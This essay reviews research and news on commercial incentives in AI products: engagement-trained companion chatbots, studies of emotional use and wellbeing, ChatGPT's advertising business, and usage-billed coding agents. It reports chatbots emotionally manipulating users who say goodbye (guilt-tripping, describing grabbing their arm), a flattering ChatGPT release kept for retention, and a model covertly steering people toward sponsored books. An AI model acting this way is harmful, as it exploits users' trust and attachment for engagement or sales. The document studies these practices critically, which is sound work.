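The version of Chai's chatbot that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Avoiding replies that users disliked brought back about twice as many extra users as choosing replies that kept them typing. This gives some support to OpenAI's view that return visits are a better sign of a useful product than time spent. But users ask for a different reply only after they notice something wrong with the first. Chai also did not measure whether returning users were happier or less lonely.

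Chai also tried training on star ratings, which worked less well than training on user behavior. Users gave four stars out of four to 84% of the messages they rated, so the ratings did little to separate good replies from mediocre ones, and reward models trained on them lengthened conversations by less than 10%.

Using ten times as many training examples also added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times the size added only 5. An app with many users can therefore collect the data to make itself more engaging, which should attract more users. Chai kept to choosing from four candidate replies. Choosing from 16 lengthened conversations by a further 14%, but it would have quadrupled the cost of generating replies, and each extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3%.

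The paper reports in its summary that conversations became up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in its detailed results is 54%, which came from adding the reward model to a differently trained version of GPT-J. GPT-J is tiny by current standards, and these older experiments are not evidence of how Chai trains its models today, let alone how Character.AI or Replika train theirs.

### When users say goodbye

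People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, which gives the app a last chance to keep them. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three collections, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

The researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user on six companion apps. It exchanged four messages with a chatbot, said goodbye, and recorded the reply, 200 times for each app. Two of the researchers judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies to be emotionally manipulative, along with 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. It falls to 31% with the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, which sent no manipulative replies.

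The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%), or hinted at something worth staying for (16%). In 13%, the chatbot acted as though the user needed its permission to leave, for instance by describing itself grabbing the user's arm. Another 3% ignored the goodbye. Some replies combined two tactics.

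De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some platforms exploit the moment when users say goodbye, but their audit doesn't show that anyone designed the apps to send these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random. Users create many of Character.AI's characters, so a jealous boyfriend who objects to being left may be following a user's script. The fiction in models' training data may also contain more dramatic partings than calm ones. Chai, which had openly trained for engagement, had the lowest rate of the five, although it may have changed its methods since 2023. However, Flourish's record suggests that a company can prevent such replies, so one that knows about them and doesn't act is choosing to allow them.

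The researchers then tested five of the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie responded with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short goodbye exchange on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

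| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
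| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the chat for significantly longer than the neutral farewell. The study's headline figure, that they raised engagement by up to 14 times, makes the effect sound larger than it was, because people who got the neutral farewell sent almost nothing afterwards. The most effective tactic added about 80 seconds and three or four messages. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, this tactic was as effective after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

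Participants stayed for reasons other than enjoyment, but an app that counted messages would have recorded all their replies as engagement. Those Jessie promised "one more thing" were curious to hear it, while some of the others replied angrily or felt they had to be polite. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the user repeated that they were leaving. One participant the chatbot had tried to restrain offered to come back later, "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

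### More use now, fewer customers later

The needy reply can raise use and still lose money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a subscriber pays $15 a month and says goodbye to a companion 20 times a month. If the needy reply keeps this person in the app 26 seconds longer each time, as in the experiment, the app gains just under nine minutes of use a month. Suppose it also annoys enough people to raise monthly cancellations from 10% to 12%. The average subscription then lasts about 8.3 months instead of 10, and the app loses $25 per subscriber. To make up that loss, each of the 72 minutes gained over those 8.3 months would have to earn 35 cents, probably far more than advertising would bring in.

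A company might well miss the increase in cancellations. In a one-week A/B test with 1,000 subscribers in each group, the extra minutes would show up on the first day. By the end of the week, about 25 people would have cancelled after neutral farewells and 30 after needy ones, a difference that could easily be chance. A company relying on this test would probably keep the needy farewells.

Market pressure is less likely to discourage the "before you go" reply. It kept people chatting longest, and although those who read it found it more manipulative, they were no more likely to want to quit than those who read the neutral farewell. As with ChatGPT's milder flattery, customers seem to penalise companies only for behaviour that irritates them.

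These results have limits. Participants saw each reply only once, but a user who hears "one more thing" every night may learn to ignore it or grow tired of it. They were also asked about quitting a hypothetical app, so nobody had paid for it or grown fond of a character. An attached user might be more forgiving of a needy reply, or even touched by it.

### Heavy use of ChatGPT

ChatGPT is not a companion app, but some people use it as one, and OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have studied them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports survey answers from 4,076 people who used ChatGPT's voice mode, including 1,743 of its heaviest users. The researchers also ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, affection or pet names, without any person reading the text.

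Only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users rarely or never showed any given emotional sign. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and in over half of all conversations for a few people. Over three months, most users' behaviour stayed level or became less emotional, while a small group's became more emotional. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in those people's lives had caused the change.

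The same team ran a trial to test cause and effect. They gave participants ChatGPT accounts and paid them $100 to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. At the end they measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use of the chatbot. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 completed the study.

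In the early summary, Phang and colleagues reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment can mislead, because how long someone talks depends partly on the version they were given. If an engaging voice drew lonely people into longer conversations, the voice and text users who talked for equally long would no longer be similar people. The revised summary, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effects from either the voice or the type of conversation.

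Participants in the trial who chose to use ChatGPT more did consistently worse, whichever version they had. Heavy use may have harmed them, but the correlation could also arise because people who were already becoming lonelier turned to the chatbot more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the results can't show how participants would have fared without it.

The lack of a randomized effect is mildly reassuring about the engaging voice, the closest thing in the trial to a product designed for attachment, but it doesn't rule out harm to a few people. Each of the nine combinations of voice and topic had about 109 participants, so if the engaging voice made five of them dependent, the group's average would barely change. Such people would probably be among the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most, and the largest number in that tenth had the engaging voice and no set topic.

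### Companionship, disclosure and wellbeing

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) reports another survey, this one of 1,131 American adults who had chosen the companion app Character.AI for themselves. Of these, 237 also shared their conversations, which contained 464,687 messages in total.

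Only 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their favourite chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Companies and researchers who ask people why they use a chatbot may therefore miss much of its use for companionship. Some of this use arises in role-play, though, and someone who writes a romance with a chatbot isn't necessarily looking for a partner.

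People who used Character.AI for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users, whether the researchers identified them by their stated reason for using it, their descriptions or their conversations. Yet in the survey answers, people who used the app more intensively reported higher wellbeing overall. This may be partly because the measure of intensity included pride in using the app, which happy customers are more likely to feel.

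Among people who used the app mainly for reasons other than companionship, each one-unit rise in intensity went with a wellbeing score 0.30 higher. The researchers estimate that this relationship was weaker by 0.31 among those who came mainly for companionship, which leaves it at about zero. Intensive companionship users were thus no worse off than occasional ones, but they didn't share the higher wellbeing of other intensive users.

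The decline in wellbeing is clearer for personal disclosure. The same calculation gives a fall of 0.30 for companionship users and a small rise of 0.08 for other users, so the companionship users who confided most in their chatbots reported the lowest wellbeing. However, neither pattern was significant when the researchers identified companionship users by their descriptions instead of their stated reason.

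Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) presents the results as though confiding in a chatbot made people feel worse. The study surveyed people only once, so it can't establish that. Of the conversations with a lot of disclosure, 61% dealt with emotional distress and 18% with suicidal thoughts. People in distress have more to confide, so they might report low wellbeing even if the chatbot helped them a little. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in the paper.

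The survey is stronger evidence against the common defence that companion apps make up for a lack of friends. People with few close contacts were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, but those who did showed no sign of closing the wellbeing gap with people who had more friends. A trial that gave companion chatbots to some isolated people and not to others would be more convincing. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, about a separate study, likewise stresses that the effects depend heavily on context. It quotes one of the researchers, Aledavood, as saying "we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us".

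### Emotional dependence and overtrust

Many of the people in these studies talk to chatbots often and affectionately, but that does not mean they depend on them. Nguyen and colleagues tried to distinguish the two in real conversations. They compiled 14 behaviours that previous research had linked to emotional overreliance, their term for reliance that has become compulsive or exclusive or has reduced a person's autonomy. They also made a separate list of 35 kinds of harm. They looked for both in 114 conversation histories that 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI had donated, leaving out histories that consisted only of role-play.

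At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, and at least one harm in 10.5%. The first figure is too high to be read as the rate of dependence. The behaviour found in the most histories was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which included asking it for stories about its life as a spy. The behaviour that occurred most often was telling the chatbot about one's private life. Behaviours closer to emotional dependence were much rarer. People turned to the chatbot for comfort in sixteen histories, said they had no need to talk to others in five, and returned compulsively to the app in one. Five histories accounted for 61% of the messages that showed any of the behaviours, a concentration similar to that among ChatGPT's heavy users.

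Compulsive use is also hard to detect in a transcript, because someone who can't stop opening an app may not mention it. Of the 63 participants whose histories had usable dates, half shared conversations covering about two and a half hours or less, which is too short to show whether they kept coming back.

People can depend emotionally on a chatbot without overtrusting it. A widower who talks to a companion chatbot every night may know that it makes things up and still feel unable to sleep without it. A warning about errors might help someone who overtrusts a chatbot, but it would do little for the widower because he already knows about them.

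Dependence and overtrust can also reinforce each other. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, tended to be more dependent on it. Someone who believes a companion understands them and cares about their interests has good reason to prefer its company. The trial's finding is also a correlation, and dependence could easily lead to trust instead, since people may come to trust what comforts them.

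The conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied suggest how dependence might lead to overtrust. In 22 of the chat histories, users treated the chatbot's personal advice as credible, and in 13 they let it settle emotional questions, such as whether they were overthinking a relationship problem. The transcripts don't show whether the advice was bad, so these users may not have overtrusted it. But people usually check relationship advice by asking someone else. A person who has stopped confiding in friends has lost that check, and may also be reluctant to find fault with their only remaining companion.

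A companion app company that measures success by retention would count this person as a success, along with someone who has plenty of friends and enjoys twenty minutes of romantic fiction before bed. To tell the two apart, the company would have to find out what its users had stopped doing since they subscribed, which its usage data doesn't record.

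## Advertising in ChatGPT

Until 2026, free users of ChatGPT brought OpenAI no direct revenue, however often they came back. That began to change on 9 February 2026, when the company started testing ads in the United States. Sam Altman had called advertising a "last resort" in 2024. Olson (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*, attributed the reversal to financial pressure, since OpenAI had burned through about $8 billion in 2025.

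### Growth since February

Sales grew fast from a small base. eMarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* describes the $100 million reported for the American test as an annualized pace, equivalent to about $12 million in six weeks. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026), however, relayed a report that the test had brought in over $100 million in six weeks. On 31 August, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that the annualized rate had reached $1 billion.

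Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gave the latest figures for annualized advertising revenue on 3 December. The rate had reached $2 billion less than a month earlier and $3 billion on Cyber Monday, one of the biggest online shopping days of the year. The $3 billion figure is extrapolated from that day's sales of about $8 million, and Friar warned against overselling it, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. The $2 billion rate is the better guide, and is about 4% of OpenAI's total annualized revenue.

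Annualized rates also overstate how much a business growing this quickly has earned. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone* reports that OpenAI expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026. If the annualized rate never exceeded $1 billion before September, $2 billion before November or $3 billion after that, ad revenue for the year can't be more than about $1.4 billion. OpenAI aims to reach $100 billion by 2030, and Digiday calculates that ad sales would have to more than triple every year to get there.

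The programme has expanded to 83 countries and has more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

### Who sees ads and how OpenAI chooses them

In the test described in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), logged-in adults on the free tier and the $8 Go plan see ads, while subscribers to Plus and more expensive plans don't. OpenAI doesn't show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. It also keeps ads away from conversations on "sensitive or regulated topics", such as health, mental health and politics.

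OpenAI matches companies' ads with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have reacted to. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. If several advertisers fit, the one most relevant to the chat comes first. OpenAI labels the ad as sponsored and sets it apart from the answer. Advertisers learn only totals, such as how many people saw or clicked on an ad. Users can dismiss an ad, ask why they are seeing it, delete their advertising data or turn off personalization.

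Free users can also opt out of ads altogether, but they then get fewer free messages a day. This makes no difference to someone who asks two questions a week but is a considerable loss for someone who hits the limit every afternoon, so the people who rely on ChatGPT most have the strongest reason to accept the ads. The February post mentions no such option for Go subscribers. To get rid of ads, they would have to move to Plus, which costs $12 more a month.

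At first, advertisers paid for views. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* that the price of a thousand views fell from $60 to $25 within weeks. At $25, OpenAI has to show about 800 ads to earn what a Plus subscriber pays in a month. By the end of August, advertisers in most campaigns paid for clicks or bid for outcomes, such as a purchase.

When advertisers pay per view, the company earns money whether or not the user cares about the product, so it benefits from frequent sessions. When they pay per click, it earns money only if the user is interested, so it also benefits from knowing who is likely to be. At $4 a click, an ad brings in 0.8 cents per view if one viewer in 500 clicks, and 4 cents if one in 100 does. The company can earn five times as much from the same number of conversations by guessing better what people want.

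### Bias, personal detail and visits

Advertising could reward OpenAI for slanting answers towards advertisers, for learning more about its users, and for getting them to come back more often. A promise that addresses one of these incentives may not address the others, though people who argue about ads in ChatGPT often treat them as a single problem.

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and lists this among the things that "will always remain true". Axios reports that an executive named Awan told reporters the same about the "core organic model". Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI has broken this promise. OpenAI also has a business reason to keep it, because people would value ChatGPT much less if they suspected advertisers of paying to influence its answers.

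The promise is hard but not impossible for outsiders to verify. A researcher could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions for several months and see whether it recommends a company more often after that company starts advertising. Comparing free accounts with paid ones would be a weaker test, because a bias in the underlying model would affect both.

OpenAI promises that advertisers cannot read users' conversations, but its own system uses them to pick ads. By August it could also draw on "context from the user's broader ChatGPT experience", depending on the country and the user's settings. A person who mentions a new baby, a tight budget and a broken washing machine is easier to sell to than one who asks for a shop's opening hours. OpenAI therefore gains if people confide in ChatGPT, even if no advertiser sees what they wrote. The ban on ads near sensitive topics limits this, but it only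 governs where an ad appears. The February post leaves open whether a conversation about an illness can affect which ad the same person sees a week later while planning a holiday. The ban is also not among the permanent promises. OpenAI described it as a rule "during our test" and said it would expand as its safeguards matured.

The third incentive is the closest to overreliance. A free user who comes to ChatGPT for every purchase gives OpenAI more chances to show an ad than one who also reads reviews and asks a friend, and OpenAI gains from that habit whether or not the answers deserve such trust. Keeping answers free of sponsors' influence doesn't remove this incentive, because those answers can still encourage another visit. When OpenAI first published its advertising principles in January 2026, it promised not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, but that is a different measure from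 the number of visits, which the company openly counts.

The ban on ads near health questions keeps OpenAI from earning ad revenue during a conversation about chest pain. But the company can still benefit later if a reassuring reply, right or wrong, makes that person more inclined to ask ChatGPT which mattress to buy.

### Sponsored recommendations in experiments

One experiment suggests that users might not notice if the promise of independent answers were broken. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalized product ads into its replies and tested it on 179 people. Participants struggled to detect the ads and even preferred the replies that contained hidden ones.

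*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 people picked an e-book from a large catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or a conversation with an AI model. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored, so people choosing without any influence would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Placing sponsored books prominently in the search results raised this only to 22.4%. When the model tried to persuade people, 61.2% chose a sponsored book. Most didn't notice that it was steering them, and a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference.

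Choosing a book is a low-stakes decision, and people might resist more if they were spending $1,000 on a laptop. The experiment also tested letting sponsors influence the conversation, which OpenAI says it does not do. OpenAI's current ads sit apart from the answer, more like the search placement, which barely changed what people chose. But a company that earns money when people buy has an incentive to let sponsors into the conversation, because the difference between the two results suggests it could sell far more, and few users would notice.

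OpenAI wrote in August that it would explore ways for businesses to interact with people "in more native ways in ChatGPT". In advertising, "native" usually means that an ad resembles the material around it. OpenAI may mean something harmless, such as letting users ask a shop questions, and it repeated in the same post that ads would stay labelled and separate. But the labels did little in the experiment once the persuasion took place in conversation, so they may protect users less as the ad format changes.

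### What other companies have done

OpenAI's large rivals differ in where they show ads. Google has put them in the AI-written answers of its search engine. In January, Olson wrote that Google was also preparing to run ads in its chatbot, although its executives said around then that they had no plans for ads in the Gemini app. Microsoft has shown ads in its chatbot, now called Copilot, since 2023.

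Meta relies more on personal details from chats than on ads in the chats themselves. Since December 2025, it has used people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. It excludes topics such as health, religion and politics, but people can opt out only by not using the assistant. Elon Musk came closest to selling placement in an assistant's answers when he told advertisers in August 2025 that xAI would let them pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. He reasoned that the best time to advertise a solution is when someone is asking for one.

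### Showing ads or winning subscribers

An ad can also cost the company that shows it money if it drives away someone who would have subscribed. At $2 billion a year, ads bring in about $2 a year for each of ChatGPT's billion or so weekly users, while a Plus subscriber pays $240 a year. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) works out when a company should give up ad income for a better chance of subscription income. In the paper, a "generative engine" is any service that writes an answer instead of listing links. Luyang Zhang of Carnegie Mellon University led the work, which is unrelated to the Character.AI survey.

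In their model, a user who hasn't subscribed asks a series of questions, and the company decides each time whether to attach an ad. It keeps track of the user with three variables:

- *S* is the user's experience with the service, which grows each time they use an answer without an ad.
- *C* is their exposure to ads, which grows each time they use an answer with one.
- *Z* is 1 if they subscribe and 0 if they do not.

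After each answer, the user either engages with it or turns to an alternative, such as a rival assistant. If the answer is worth *v* to the user and the alternative is worth *v*₀, the chance that they engage is e^*v* / (e^*v* + e^*v*₀). This chance is 50% if the two are worth the same and 73% if the answer is worth one unit more. The user then stays or leaves for good, with experience making them more likely to stay and seeing ads making them more likely to leave. They subscribe and stop seeing ads once *S* passes a threshold that depends on the price and the user.

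The company shows an ad if the income it expects from the ad now is at least as large as the future income it expects to lose by showing it. An answer costs the same to produce with or without an ad, so computing costs don't affect the immediate comparison. In the following example, which uses made-up figures, an ad earns 4 cents if the user engages.

| User | Chance of engaging | Expected ad income | Future income lost | Best choice |
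|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly notices ads | 75% | 3.0 cents | 2.0 cents | Show the ad |
| Dislikes ads | 75% | 3.0 cents | 5.0 cents | No ad |
| Hardly notices ads, but rivals have improved | 60% | 2.4 cents | 2.5 cents | No ad |

The last row illustrates Zhang and colleagues' conclusion about competition. Better rivals make fewer ads worth showing, because people become less likely to engage with an answer that carries an ad, and a user's goodwill becomes more valuable when that user is harder to keep. People close to subscribing should also see fewer ads, because one more good answer may persuade them to subscribe. For them, a higher subscription price or a higher cost of serving free users strengthens the case for leaving the ad out, while a higher cost of serving subscribers weakens it.

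The researchers also simulated 500 users over 20 periods. A company that always showed ads earned more at first but ended up with fewer users and subscribers. A company that never showed ads gained the most subscribers but had the greatest initial cost. The most profitable policy varied with the user and the question. A company that started with many ads could not fully make up the loss by removing them later.

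These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that users learn how good the service is only from answers without ads. If ChatGPT gives the same answer with or without an ad, as OpenAI promises, users presumably learn just as much from either, and the case for holding back ads is weaker. The basic version also assumes that subscribers never cancel, whereas more than half of OpenAI's leave within a year. Zhang and colleagues show how to relax this assumption. They also seem undecided about whether ads encourage people to subscribe. The main model assumes that seeing more ads lowers the threshold for subscribing, perhaps because people will pay to escape them, but an extension in the appendix assumes that ads make subscribing less likely.

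Zhang and colleagues write that a company's total payoff can be higher when ads are less profitable. This is puzzling because, with everything else equal, it should not be possible for a company that follows the best policy. If ads became more profitable, the company could make the same choices and collect more for each ad.

OpenAI's behaviour doesn't fully fit the model. It expanded its advertising in a year when its rivals grew stronger, and it sells Go, a paid plan with ads, a type of plan the model leaves out. A lack of cash may explain this. In the model, a company that gives less weight to future income should show more ads, and a company that needs money this year may have little choice but to give future income less weight.

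Under the decision rule, profit is a good guide to welfare only as far as users can judge what an ad did for them. The company counts harm to users only through the income it loses when they engage less, leave or decide not to subscribe. Suppose an ad brings in 3 cents, and the advertiser gains no more from it than it pays. If the ad wastes 5 cents' worth of the user's time and money and the user notices, the company may lose more than 3 cents in future income and will leave the ad out, which is the right decision for everyone. If the user never connects a poor purchase with the ad, the company loses perhaps 1 cent and shows the ad. The company may also leave out an ad that would have saved users money, because they resent seeing it.

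### Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned on the day the test began. Two days later, in a guest essay for The New York Times, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*, Hitzig objected to building advertising on what people had told ChatGPT. Hitzig accepted that AI is expensive to run and did not oppose advertising in principle. But Hitzig wrote that people had confided their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs in part because they thought they were talking to something with no agenda of its own, and argued that ads based on such material could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent.

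Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried that later ones would not. Facebook had also begun with promises about privacy and users' control over their data, which Hitzig says eroded as its advertising business grew. On this view, OpenAI's good intentions in February matter less than the incentives it will have once it depends on advertising income.

In August, OpenAI repeated its February promises about independent answers and private conversations, but its advertising business has come to look more like Facebook's. OpenAI now offers advertisers "custom audiences", which let them target chosen groups of people, and a "pixel", a piece of code that reports what visitors do on the advertiser's website. It has also recruited from Facebook's parent company, according to The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices*. None of this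 breaks OpenAI's promises. Ads make up about 4% of its revenue, so it hasn't yet faced the pressure that Hitzig predicted.

Hitzig rejected the idea that OpenAI must either show ads or shut out people who can't pay, and proposed three alternatives. The first was a cross-subsidy, in which businesses that use AI to replace valuable labour would pay a surcharge towards free access for everyone else, much as American telephone companies pay into a fund that supports service in remote areas. The second was to keep ads but put the use of personal data under a body with independent members and real power over the company. The third was to give control of users' data to a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in the users' interest.

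The cross-subsidy is the only option that would remove all three incentives, since there would be no advertisers. It is also the hardest for one company to adopt alone. Business customers can move to a rival that doesn't charge extra, so it would probably take a law or an industry-wide agreement. An oversight body or a data trust could limit how OpenAI uses what people confide, but neither would do much to reduce its incentive to get people to use ChatGPT more often.

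OpenAI had that last incentive before it sold ads. It was already counting return visits years earlier, and in April 2025 it released a flattering version of ChatGPT partly because users came back to it more. Hitzig acknowledged that the company already optimized for daily users. Advertising strengthens the incentive, but not by much so far, because it brings in only $2 a user.

### Anthropic's pledge and the cost of free access

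Five days before OpenAI's test began, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads in a post called *Claude is a space to think*. The company ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements users had not asked for. It also argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would give a company a reason to maximize how much people use its product. Anthropic then ran Super Bowl commercials mocking the idea of ads in a chatbot.

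Altman called the commercials dishonest because they showed an assistant slipping ads into its advice, which OpenAI had promised not to do. He added that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI wants to reach the billions who can't pay for a subscription. The first complaint was fair, but the second was less so because Claude has a free version, though far fewer people use it.

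Anthropic's pledge deals well with biased answers and with the use of what people confide to sell them things, but it doesn't remove the reward for heavy use. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charging by usage, and an extra million tokens is worth more to it than an extra ad view is to OpenAI. Its consumer subscriptions, like other companies', depend on renewal. Anthropic also left room to change the pledge, saying it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider.

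The strongest argument for OpenAI's choice is that ads let people use a good assistant without paying. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, and most of them either can't afford $20 a month or don't think it is worth that much. Many would surely rather see ads than lose access. The argument gets stronger as the programme spreads to countries such as India, where a Plus subscription takes a larger share of a typical income.

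For now, advertisers pay for little of that access. ChatGPT was free for more than three years before it carried ads. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion this year, and $2 billion of ad sales would cover less than a twentieth of that. Investors are covering most of the rest, and they won't do so forever. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts OpenAI's projected 2026 revenue at about $35 billion, which makes ads a minor source of income this year on any estimate.

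The argument that ads fund free access justifies some advertising, but not every kind. Ads matched only to the current question would also help pay for free use and would give OpenAI less reason to want people's secrets, though they would probably earn less per view. OpenAI could measure the difference by comparing users who have turned personalization off with similar users who have left it on, and then report how much free access the use of past conversations pays for.

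## Coding agents billed by use

Coding agents read a program's files, edit them, run tests and try again with little supervision. The best known are GitHub Copilot, the code editor Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A single request to a coding agent can bring its seller several dollars, whereas one view of an advertisement in ChatGPT earns OpenAI a few cents at most. All four agents come with subscriptions, but their sellers now charge extra for heavy use, so customers increasingly pay for the tokens that an agent wastes.

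### How an agent runs up a bill

A language model retains nothing between steps, so the agent's software sends it the whole history of the task each time. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents used roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code, and nearly all of the difference was input. Sellers reduce the cost by caching text the model has already processed and charging less when the model reads it again. Even so, rereading old text was the largest expense at every stage of the work for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only model whose bills the researchers broke down.

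Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. In each round it writes 1,000 tokens and gets back 3,000 more from files or test results, so the history grows by 4,000. Over *n* rounds, the model reads 20,000*n* + 2,000*n*(*n* − 1) tokens. The table shows the cost at the rates in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, excluding any extra charge for storing text in the cache.

| | 20 rounds | 40 rounds |
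|---|---|---|
| New input, $8 per million tokens | 96,000 tokens, $0.77 | 176,000 tokens, $1.41 |
| Input reread from the cache, $0.20 per million | 1,064,000 tokens, $0.21 | 3,744,000 tokens, $0.75 |
| Output, $40 per million | 20,000 tokens, $0.80 | 40,000 tokens, $1.60 |
| Total | $1.78 | $3.76 |

Doubling the number of rounds more than triples the tokens and slightly more than doubles the bill. Without the cache, the shorter task would cost about $10. Many real sessions are larger, and CloudZero, which sells software for tracking such costs, says a serious session costs $5 to $15.

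Extra rounds don't necessarily produce better work. Bai and colleagues compared four runs of each problem and found that the most expensive cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy rose a little between the cheapest run and the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) also found that token use varies widely between runs of the same task.

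Customers also can't easily predict the bill. Bai and colleagues had the models estimate their own token use before starting, and the estimates were usually too low and correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use (0.39 at best). If the first attempt fails and the developer asks for another, a seller that charges by use is paid for both.

### The seller's margin under each plan

Anthropic does not publish what each model costs to run. If its company-wide average running cost of about 15 cents per dollar of revenue also applied to Fable 5.2's list prices, the 20-round task would cost Anthropic about 27 cents. The table compares what Anthropic would earn from one developer in a month under metered billing and under a $20 plan with no usage cap.

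| Developer's month | Cost to serve | Margin if metered | Margin on a $20 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks of 20 rounds | $11 | $61 | $9 |
| The same 40 tasks, taking 40 rounds each | $23 | $128 | −$3 |
| 100 tasks of 20 rounds | $27 | $151 | −$7 |

In the second row, the agent takes twice as many rounds to do the same work. The metered seller's margin more than doubles, while the flat-fee seller starts losing money. A flat-fee seller therefore has a direct reason to train an efficient agent, while a metered seller has that reason only if customers notice the waste and can switch to another seller.

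Billing by use discourages developers from relying on the agent casually, although the seller earns more from whatever reliance remains. On a flat plan, another request adds nothing to the bill, so developers have little reason not to try the agent on everything. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people in a puzzle experiment asked for AI help more often when it was cheaper. At $1.78 a task, a developer whose time costs $60 an hour would save money by doing any task that takes less than about two minutes by hand.

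### Why sellers introduced limits and credits

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has given the plainest explanation for moving to usage-based billing. Its Copilot plans used to include a monthly number of "premium requests", and one request could be a quick question or hours of autonomous work. In April 2026 GitHub announced that it would replace these requests on 1 June with credits worth one cent each (Licensing School, *GitHub Copilot moves to usage-based billing*). GitHub (2026) wrote that it had absorbed much of the rising cost of long sessions and that the old model was "no longer sustainable". According to Neowin's *It's official*, use had grown so fast that Microsoft had temporarily stopped accepting new customers for several individual plans.

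Subscription prices stayed the same, but the $10 Pro plan now includes $10 of credits, which agents use up at each model's list price. At Anthropic's prices for Fable 5.2, the credits would cover five of the 20-round tasks. Simple code completions remain unlimited.

The other sellers had already moved in this direction. In June 2025 Cursor replaced a monthly allowance of 500 requests with $20 worth of model use at list prices, then apologised and offered refunds after subscribers faced unexpected charges. Anthropic added weekly limits to its subscriptions that August, saying that a few people were running Claude Code around the clock. In October OpenAI began selling extra credits for Codex, which it includes in ChatGPT subscriptions.

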